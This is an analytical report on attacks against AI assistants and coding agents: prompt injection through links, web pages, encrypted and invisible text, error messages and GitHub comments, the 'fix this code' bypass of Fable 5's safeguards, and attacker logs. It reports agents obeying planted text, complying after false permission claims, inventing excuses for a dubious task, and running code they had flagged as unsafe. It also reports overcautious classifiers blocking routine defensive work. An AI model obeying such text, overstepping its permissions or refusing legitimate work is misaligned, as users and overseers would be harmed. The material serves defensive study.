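On August 18, two days before Adversa's post, Varonis, another security vendor, published *CoSnitch* (2026), about a data leak in Microsoft Copilot. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise. Varonis names Copilot Personal, a different product, and the United Nations University also says the flaw affected only that version.

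The attack began with a link that opened Copilot with a prompt already filled in. Normally the user would still have to press Enter, but an undocumented addition to the link made the prompt run at once. The prompt could make Copilot search the user's connected accounts, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and fetch a web address containing the results. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email with a password in it.

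The link placed this unencrypted prompt where the user's own words go, so it had the user's authority, and an instruction hierarchy would have offered little protection. Varonis encoded only the outgoing data, partly to avoid filters that look for passwords. In Adversa's attack on Grok, encryption concealed the incoming instruction.

Varonis found the undocumented addition by asking Copilot why prompts couldn't run automatically. Copilot gave technical explanations with its refusals, and in one it named the setting and described the protections that supposedly disabled it. The link worked when the researchers built it as Copilot had described.

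A second flaw did involve planted text. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden instructions on the page could make it save the attacker's text to its permanent memory. The text then influenced every later conversation until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password. Varonis used this flaw to make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Its account is detailed, but, as with Grok, the evidence consists of demonstrations without an overall success rate.

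### What a code tool adds to encoded jailbreaks

Encoded instructions are an old way to jailbreak chatbots. Adversa AI cites CipherChat, which showed that models could hold a conversation in cipher, and CodeChameleon, which put a scrambled request and the function for unscrambling it in the same prompt. The model had no code interpreter in either case, so it had to do the decoding itself.

This restricts the attacker to simple codes. In a cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, "cat" becomes "fdw". The model can decode each letter separately, and it has probably seen many examples in training. Base64, a common way of writing data as ordinary characters, is similarly easy because each group of four characters can be decoded into three bytes on its own.

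The encryption used against Grok is much harder to decode. The program derives a key by repeating a calculation many times, then encrypts each block with it in 14 rounds of mixing. A mistake at any step ruins the result. A language model can't do these calculations reliably token by token, but a short Python program does them almost instantly.

A guard classifier built on a language model might recognise a request in base64, since it may be able to decode the text just as the target does. But if the request is strongly encrypted and the agent needs code to decrypt it, even a guard as capable as the agent's own model can't read it unless the guard can run code too. The attack fails if the agent has no code tool or refuses to decrypt a stranger's text, because its model then never reads the instruction.

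### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that most software doesn't display. One group, called Tags, contains invisible counterparts of ordinary letters. A person reading an email that contains them sees nothing unusual, but the tokenizer still receives them. According to Cisco, the tokenizer splits each one into a tag part and an ordinary character, from which the model can reconstruct the hidden text.

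In January 2024, *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's site Embrace The Red, described an early example of invisible text triggering a tool call. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, had used such text to make ChatGPT call its image generator.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow invisible instructions, using 8,308 outputs from five models. According to the blog Future Humanism, each prompt contained a trivia question with an obvious answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. Graves varied the encoding, the strength of any hint about the hidden text, the framing of the instruction and whether the model had tools.

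One of the two encodings used Tags, and the other used two invisible characters to represent the zeros and ones of binary code. At eight bits per letter, a five-letter word takes 40 invisible characters instead of five. To read the word, the model has to group the bits and convert each group to a letter, which is easy with a program but prone to mistakes without one.

Tools made the models much more likely to obey hidden instructions. Winsome Marketing, a marketing company that summarised the study, reports that access to code execution raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 0.8% to 49.2%. An obvious explanation is that the tool lets Haiku decode text it couldn't otherwise read, as with the encrypted page. Its rate without tools is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed most often, at 71.2% overall. The other three models were Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o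 mini.

These rates don't measure attacks on a working agent, because a wrong trivia answer does no harm and the model had no competing user task to abandon. Leaving out the visible hint about hidden text may also lower the rate, but including it makes the attack less secret. Still, the study shows that a developer can miss most of the problem by testing a model without its tools.

Results for a product can also differ from those for the model inside it. In 2025, the security company FireTail used invisible text to plant a false meeting link in a calendar entry that Gemini read. Cyber Security News reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip Tags characters. But Graves found Claude models that followed invisible instructions. Both results could be right if Anthropic's app removed the invisible characters before the text reached the model and Graves' setup didn't. In that case,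 a developer who builds an agent on such a model would have to remove them.

### Stripping characters and checking decoded text

The simplest remedy here is to remove invisible characters. Cisco points out that a few lines of Python can delete the whole Tags group, but that this may also remove characters with legitimate uses. The flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales contain Tags characters. Other invisible characters join the figures in family emojis and affect how Persian words look. A careful filter could keep the short sequences that real emojis need and delete long runs, which ordinary text rarely needs.

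The software should clean tool results and the output of code before either the guard classifier or the agent reads them. Cleaning does not help against encrypted text, which consists of ordinary visible characters.

Checking text again after decoding addresses encryption more directly. However the attacker hides an instruction, it must eventually reach the model in a form the model can understand. A guard that reads every tool result, including the output of the agent's own programs, may catch it at that point. Adversa says its product stopped a version of the Grok attack on a coding agent as soon as the decrypted text appeared. Adversa sells the product, and it reported only this one test and no figure for false alarms.

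An attacker could respond by writing the instruction in a simple cipher before encrypting it, so that decryption produces text that the model can read but the guard doesn't recognise. Utevsky suggested to The Register that an attacker could also split an instruction into several encrypted pieces, each harmless alone, and have a program join them. Adversa hasn't demonstrated this. Splitting would defeat a guard that checks each piece separately, but not one that also checks the joined text. Even a guard that checks the plain text can misclassify it after small changes in wording or spelling.

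Blocking every page that contains encrypted data would cause too many false alarms, because such data has many normal uses. Adversa AI recommends flagging an unreadable block for review when it comes with decryption instructions. It also suggests raising an alert when an agent reads untrusted content, runs code and then contacts an unfamiliar server.

### Blocking outgoing links

The Grok theft relied on a way to send data out, which Gemini's Python tool didn't have. Blocking such routes works the same way against plain, encrypted and invisible instructions because nobody has to recognise the instruction, but it is difficult to find every route.

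Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* had already shown in 2024 that Grok could leak data through images. In the iOS app of the social network X, Grok loaded images from outside servers, so an injected instruction could place private data in an image's address. Microsoft tried to prevent such leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a list of approved domains, but Willison explained that the list was too broad and included a Microsoft domain that forwarded requests to other sites. According to TechRadar, Microsoft patched another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2026, called SearchLeak, in which data got past the restriction through Bing.

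| Product | Year | Route out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok in X's iOS app | 2024 | Image loaded from the attacker's server |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2025 | Image address on an approved domain that forwarded the request |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2026 | Request relayed by Bing |
| Copilot Personal | 2026 | Tool for fetching web pages |
| Grok's web chat | 2026 | Browsing tool |

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot that begin with an email. Each fix to Copilot seems to have closed one route and left others open. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products.

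An agent can't browse the web if every outgoing request is blocked. Adversa recommends asking the user before the agent contacts a new destination, and showing the complete address with all the data filled in. On Grok, this would have shown users their name and prompts before the data was sent. The protection depends on users reading the address, which they may stop doing if the agent asks often.

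Blocking links also prevents only data theft. It would not have stopped the instruction that altered Copilot's memory, which caused harm without sending any user data to the attacker, or the Gemini jailbreak, whose answer appeared in the ordinary chat window.

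## Changes of wording: Claude Fable 5 and the Talos prompt logs

Encryption and invisible characters conceal instructions that a filter might otherwise recognise. In some fields, including computer security, attackers have nothing to conceal because honest users ask for the same help in the same words. In June 2026, researchers got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to work on software flaws by asking it to fix code rather than review it. Two months later, Cisco Talos published an analysis of attackers' prompt logs, in which simply claiming to have permission was often enough to get help.

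### "Fix this code"

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with guard classifiers that screen for dangerous security requests and answers. When they block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

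Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards. Their paper is unpublished, but Anthropic sent a paper on bypassing Fable 5 to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She doesn't name its authors, though her description of the paper matches Anthropic's account of the Amazon report.

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", they got usable output, which they turned into scripts for testing the fixes. Turning the output into scripts took several manual steps.

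The second request involves most of the same work as the first, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A test script can also come close to an attack, because checking that a flaw is fixed means trying to exploit it. Anthropic reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

This was barely an agent attack, because people carried the work from one step to the next, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes a loop in which the model ran tools by itself. It was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because no third party was involved. The case still matters for agents because programmers give coding agents this kind of request every day, and an agent could probably do much of the manual work itself.

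### Withdrawal and return

On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order used a power under a 2018 export law. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, quote an expert who said the department had never used that power. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models over the internet and export rules don't cover remote access.

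The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### The dispute over the danger

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The bypass made this worry more pressing. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes the reasoning that if American researchers could get around the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

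Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the workaround had opened the more advanced model's full cyber abilities and that Anthropic had been slow to take the problem seriously. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

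Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws exposed by the bypass minor and previously known, and says that other public models can find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested this and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic warned that recalling models over findings like these would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

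More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, led the effort. The signatories described models in this class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders repeatedly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she argued that removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defence. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, which is a reason for some caution, but she was quick to criticise the company's remedy a few weeks later.

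The safeguard failed in one sense, since Fable 5 carried out a request it had refused when the wording was different. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) took this view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that the restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic describes the behaviour as a borderline case that its safeguards block out of caution.

The danger of the failure is harder to determine. Officials would need an example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models couldn't to support the claim about full cyber abilities, and Fox Business quotes none. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results were harmless, but much weaker evidence that the technique is, because the researchers had tried it on flaws that weaker models can also find. Nobody has shown publicly whether the same request would have led Fable 5 to flaws that only a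 model of its class can find.

### Why the text tells a filter so little

After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four classes into which its classifiers sort security work.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block for now |
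| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, block many others as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

"Dual use" means that the same work serves attackers and defenders. A request to fix some code could fall into any of the last three classes, depending on how hard the flaws are to find, and nobody knows how hard they are until the model has examined the code. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but a good fix for an obscure flaw reveals the flaw to whoever asked for it.

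For high-risk work, Anthropic says that context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The code contains neither fact. A user may state them in the request, but an attacker can type the same statement.

A little probability shows how serious this is. If a filter sees only the text $x$, the odds that its author is an attacker are

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid x)}{P(\text{defender}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{attacker})}{P(x\mid\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}.$$

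If attackers and defenders are equally likely to write $x$, the first factor on the right is 1, and the text doesn't help the filter distinguish between them. If one in every 1,000 people who send such a request is an attacker, the filter can either let that person through or turn away the 999 defenders as well. An attacker can push the first factor below 1 by choosing words that defenders use more often than attackers do.

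Better training could correct a guard that misreads a hyphenated injection, but even a guard that interpreted a dual-use request perfectly might have no way to tell which answer is right.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier handles an attacker who keeps rephrasing.

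As a result, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this. Some of these errors are deliberate, because the company blocks requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and had already made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to CyberScoop, security workers were joking on launch day that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

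In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris calls the result "friendly fire". She argues that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use open or foreign models.

Her two arguments conflict slightly. If weaker models can find the same flaws, a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses little on those flaws. The defender loses more on difficult flaws, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, and an attacker would also gain most from Fable 5 on those.

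In August, Anthropic narrowed its safety margin in biology, cutting Fable 5's blocks in that field by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and then retrained the classifier. The same method may achieve less for code, because a description of harmless bug fixing also fits much of what an attacker would ask for.

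### Universal jailbreaks and Pliny's claims

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, and the company puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with the same technique. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It expects universal jailbreaks to turn up eventually and aims to make them hard to find.

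Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed something that sounded close to one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny announced shortly after the launch that Fable 5 was "liberated". The method supposedly used several agents to write prompts and produced useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt.

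Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of these outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's conversational refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers in place. That distinction is sound, because trained refusal and a guard classifier can fail independently. Still, screenshots chosen by the jailbreaker and an assessment by the model's maker are a poor basis for deciding who was right.

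0DIN, which promotes its own jailbreak scanner, was running a catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 when access ended. Eleven had worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Because the suspension cut the test short, 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum, and the real improvement is probably smaller than the difference between these counts. 0DIN also says Pliny's post brought the model to regulators' attention, whereas Anthropic says the Amazon report did.

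### A scale for severity

The episode exposed the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
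|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or stays confidential | Already public |

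Raters add up the scores to get an initial level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for instance, there is no quick remedy or the jailbreak led to one very serious flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month would receive a high rating, on the assumption that no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today rates CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

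By this logic, the "fix this code" technique would also score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models matched its results, even though the wording is now public and takes no skill to use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that score. The score also depends on what the testers happened to try, and the same wording might have earned a much higher one if they had tried it on harder flaws.

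The scale also does not suit prompt injection. A planted email that makes an agent forward an inbox may do great damage to its victim, but it gives the attacker no hacking expertise, which the scale's first axis measures.

### The Talos logs

Researchers and a famous jailbreaker produced the attacks on Fable 5, while the evidence from Cisco Talos comes from users, many of whom had criminal aims. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the computer where the tool runs. On August 4, 2026, Talos published its analysis of what it calls a significant corpus of these logs, but it did not say how many it had collected.

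Most of the cases clearly involve AI agents. In two long sessions with a Chinese-speaking operator, one coding agent took more than 4,200 actions with its tools, mostly shell commands. The operator usually gave it a goal and an occasional hint, and the agent chose and carried out the steps.

Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks for fooling the models, and it reported nothing like the strings that automated searches produce. These attackers may have had little use for such methods. A forged marker gives a stranger's text the authority of the user, and someone typing into their own coding agent already has that authority.

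The report lists the attackers' tactics but gives no counts. One of the most common was claiming to own the target. Some attackers said the work was part of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people attack practice systems. Others split the work into pieces or stored a general permission in files that the agent read at the start of every session.

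### Claims of permission

One operator was building a system to send real emails to tens of millions of old addresses to see which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the sender and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of an old site called Tubely. The model reversed itself based on that claim alone and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for why the lists carried the names of unrelated companies.

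Models were inconsistent even with the same person. Across 64 sessions with a Brazilian operator, the agent refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also declined to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, active attacks followed a short statement such as "it's my own site". The agent also helped turn a demonstration into a working password-guessing tool, which tried about 1.9 million candidates without finding a valid one.

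The Chinese-speaking operator kept describing the work as a capture-the-flag contest, although the targets appeared to be live services. They included surveillance cameras, and the agent found recordings that anyone could open without an account.

To avoid repeating such claims, a Russian-speaking fraudster wrote into the agent's permanent memory that every target had prior approval and that the model should not question the user's intentions. In the Copilot flaw that Varonis found, an outsider's web page altered the memory against the user's interests. Here the user altered it, so blocking outsiders would not have prevented the change.

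The user can also loosen the limits on tools. One French-speaking operator pre-approved 121 command patterns in the agent's settings, so it could run matching commands with few interruptions. The resulting system had a list of 9,180 internet hosts to attack and collected data from 54 targets.

VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes similar evidence from another set of recovered logs. In these logs, analysed by OpenAnalysis, an attacker repeatedly presented an intrusion as an authorised test of a company's defences.

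Nick Biasini of Talos had hoped that the models would offer more protection, but acknowledged in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that they are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for flaws for a living. Anthropic faces the same problem with high-risk security work. Its policy is to block such work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it has verified, which makes the decision depend on who is asking rather than how the request is worded.

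### Splitting a task

A guard that judges each request separately can approve every step of an attack, because the harm may only be visible when the steps are seen together. For example, listing a company's public servers and checking whether a login page limits the number of attempts are both ordinary work.

The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran several campaigns over a period of months, systematically divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent knew the overall goal. They also preferred neutral verbs to words that suggest an attack. Talos found little or no sign of refusals in the recovered files. It also found evidence of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* credits the detailed analysis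 of the toolkit to Oasis Security.

In a Hephaestus campaign, software that the attacker controls combines the agents' results. The model never has to receive all the pieces together, as it would with the split encrypted instruction that Utevsky suggested, so a guard would have to connect requests from different sessions to recognize their combined purpose.

Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. An attacker can make such patterns harder to detect by spreading the work over several accounts or providers. Axios reports that some of the attackers appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts.

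### Refusals in the logs

Talos concludes that the safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged. Its clearest example is an operator who asked for tools to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic. After some questions, the model supplied the basic tools. It objected only later, when nearly 2,000 Android televisions appeared as attacking machines, and it kept objecting when the operator insisted that they were virtual machines.

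In another case, a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram. The Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to a model without safeguards. That model's agent copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

These refusals still had some effect. The first operator had to argue for every repair to tools they barely understood, and the second lost time and the use of the preferred model. Talos also describes novices who frequently received requests from a model for proof of authorisation, sometimes with a reference to the law against unauthorised access. Repeating the words "bug bounty" got past only some of these objections.

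### Whose logs became public

Biasini told Axios that Talos found the logs because attackers had exposed them online by accident. Careless attackers are therefore overrepresented, and they may be less likely than skilled groups to use searched strings or ciphers. The absence of these methods from the logs is good evidence that many attackers don't need them, but not that nobody uses them.

The sample may also make the safeguards look weaker than they are. An attacker who gave up after one refusal would leave a short log and no stolen data, so Talos would have less to find and less reason to write about it. Talos chose its examples to cover the range of what it found, and it does not report how many requests the models refused or which versions complied.

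Some of the claims of permission were probably true. Talos says it often couldn't tell whether a person was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model. One set of files appeared to belong to a genuine researcher in a private bug bounty, with lists of permitted and forbidden targets, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings. That case shouldn't count as a failed safeguard, but a careful fraudster's opening prompts could look exactly the same.

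## Planted text in automated software pipelines

Many software projects now run a coding agent automatically whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change. This lets a stranger put text in front of an agent that holds the project's credentials, whereas the attackers in the Talos logs typed into their own agents. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched public projects for this weakness and found 4,174 workflows that an outsider could hijack.

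### How a comment reaches the agent

GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code, lets them define workflows, which are series of steps that run automatically after some event. A workflow might test every proposed change. In an agentic workflow, one step passes text to an agent. On a public project, an outsider can often supply that text by opening an issue (a bug report or request), commenting on one, or submitting a pull request (a proposed code change).

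The project gives the agent permissions to do its work. The agent may have a token for changing the repository, keys for other services and a shell for running commands. The stranger has none of these and needs the agent to use them.

The study's main example is Google's official component for running its Gemini CLI agent in GitHub workflows. A comment that begins with the agent's name starts the workflow, which copies the comment into a prompt template and labels it as untrusted. Gemini CLI adds its own safety instructions and sends everything to the model. The agent can run only a short list of shell commands, such as those that display and search files, and can post comments on the issue.

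Some workflows start the agent only when a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, asks for it. An attacker can still hide the instruction in a part of the comment that GitHub doesn't display, or post something harmless and edit it after the maintainer approves it but before the agent reads it.

### Finding hijackable workflows

Fendley and colleagues built a program called JAW that starts by reading a workflow's code. Between the event and the agent there are usually several conditions, such as a required word at the start of a comment. If the conditions along one path are $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_n$, an outsider can reach the agent only if

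$$\gamma_1 \wedge \gamma_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \gamma_n$$

is true for some choice of the text that the outsider controls. JAW gives this formula to a constraint solver, which either finds suitable text or shows that none exists. (Some paths contain code that JAW can't analyse, and it leaves those undecided.)

JAW then runs a private copy of the workflow with fake credentials. It tags the outsider's text to see where it ends up in the prompt and what warnings surround it. It also replaces the model's replies with test calls to the agent's tools and observes which ones the software carries out.

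Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a text to plant and lists the $m$ tool calls it should cause. JAW checks that the software would allow those calls, then runs the whole workflow. If the agent makes the first $k$ calls, the attempt scores $k/m$, and Claude revises the text. JAW can therefore measure how far each failed attempt got, whereas AutoInject had to rely on another model's guess to rank its failed attempts.

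The researchers collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 templates from n8n, another automation platform. JAW could hijack 4,174 of the GitHub workflows (3.7%) and eight of the n8n templates. The GitHub collection included workflows without agents, so the share of agentic workflows at risk must be higher, but the study doesn't report it.

The vulnerable GitHub workflows rely on 15 shared components, including official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. A flaw in one component can expose many projects, and fixing it can protect them. The researchers set the permissions used in the tests, so the number of vulnerable workflows might overstate the potential harm to projects with tighter settings.

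### The wording that worked

The text that hijacked Google's component looked like a bug report about a failed login. It then gave a diagnostic procedure for the AI agent to follow, supposedly to help the maintainers. The procedure was to collect technical details and post them as a comment. Those details included the project's credentials, although the text contained no request for a password or key.

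The limits on commands didn't prevent this. Gemini CLI removed the credentials from the environment of any program the agent started, but they remained in the agent's own process, where one of the permitted commands could read them.

Text that persuades the model can still fail at this last step. Fendley and colleagues compared JAW with AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak method, and with an evolutionary search, allowing each up to ten rounds per trial. The table shows the number of models, out of three, on which each method achieved the attacker's goal.

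| Workflow component | Limits on commands | AutoDAN-Turbo | Evolutionary search | JAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ask-bonk | No | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On Gemini CLI, both older methods got two of the three models to attempt a harmful call, but the software blocked it. JAW identified in advance which calls the software would allow. Without its analysis of the conditions for starting the agent, JAW succeeded in only one of the nine cases, because comments that didn't meet those conditions never reached the agent.

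### What the vendors fixed

GitHub, Google and Anthropic all paid bounties for the reports. By the time of the May 2026 paper, the researchers had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations. Google fixed its Gemini component, but the paper doesn't explain how or describe any change by GitHub or Anthropic. The vulnerable examples include two official Anthropic components, one marked as acknowledged and the other as having earned a bounty.

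### Tests of private products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports serious flaws in two proprietary products, although companies that sell agents might be expected to review their code more carefully than the average public project. The team, at IBM Research, attacked both products in 2025 and had access to the code of at least one.

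One GitHub assistant located bugs and proposed repairs when a developer tagged an issue. An attacker could hide instructions inside a link with no visible text, so the developer who applied the tag saw nothing wrong. When an invented error message in the issue contradicted the project's code, the assistant also often treated the message as correct.

The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved shell commands, but two of them had little-known options that could start other programs. The testers used these options to open a connection to their own server and reach storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The developers had argued that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because a person can't consent to text they can't see.

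The other product let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model warned that the code might be unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page also let them run any code without the model.

### Friendly Fire: checking code by running it

AI companies promote coding agents as a way to check other people's software for security flaws. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, describes how attackers can exploit this use. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an ordinary Python library, and added a malicious program and a script that launched it. They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the security of the modified copy. Both agents ran the malicious program on the user's machine.

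A short passage in the library's README, the file that introduces a project, recommended the script as a security checker, and the script mentioned well-known checking tools. To make the malicious program look legitimate, the researchers included harmless source code with a matching name, as if someone had compiled the program from it. Nothing in the planted text told the agents to disregard their user.

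The agents ran in modes where a classifier, rather than a person, approves most commands. Here the classifier had to judge a request to run a security script during a security review, which fit the user's task. An earlier, blunter attack was less successful: the AI Now Institute reports that the maintainer of the testing tool jqwik planted an instruction for agents to delete its tests and code, and that Claude Code detected and refused it, although some other agents didn't.

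Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway.

The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They tested one library and didn't try to break out of a sandbox. They informed both companies, although the companies' disclosure policies exclude attacks of this kind.

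The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody can fix the problem within the model, and that agents able to run code shouldn't read untrusted data at all. One demonstration can't establish the first claim, since a future model might resist planted text. The advice about permissions is better supported, because planted text can't trick an agent into running an untrusted program if the agent has no way to run it.

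### CARI: instructions in an error message

Programmers often work on one part of a system while colleagues or other companies run the rest. If another part returns an error, a coding agent reads the message and tries to fix the problem. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the part that returns the error.

The agent's task was to repair a failing test in a small to-do application, written in Python, Go, Java or Rust. The attacker's server answered the agent's requests with an error and false advice on how to recover. Ten versions of the advice aimed at different harms, such as sending out a private key, installing an untrusted package or repeating a test endlessly. Each version was tried 15 times with every combination of five models and the four languages, and the attack succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%).

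That total includes some mild harms. One attack succeeded in every trial, but it counted as a success if the agent's output contained a particular network address, which an agent might well print while debugging. Attempts to steal a private key succeeded in 98% of trials, though all the keys were fake and the agent could run commands without asking for approval.

In the most informative experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the planted text byte-for-byte identical, changed only where the agent found it, and made sure that the agent read it in every case.

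| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document written beforehand | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Server's reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

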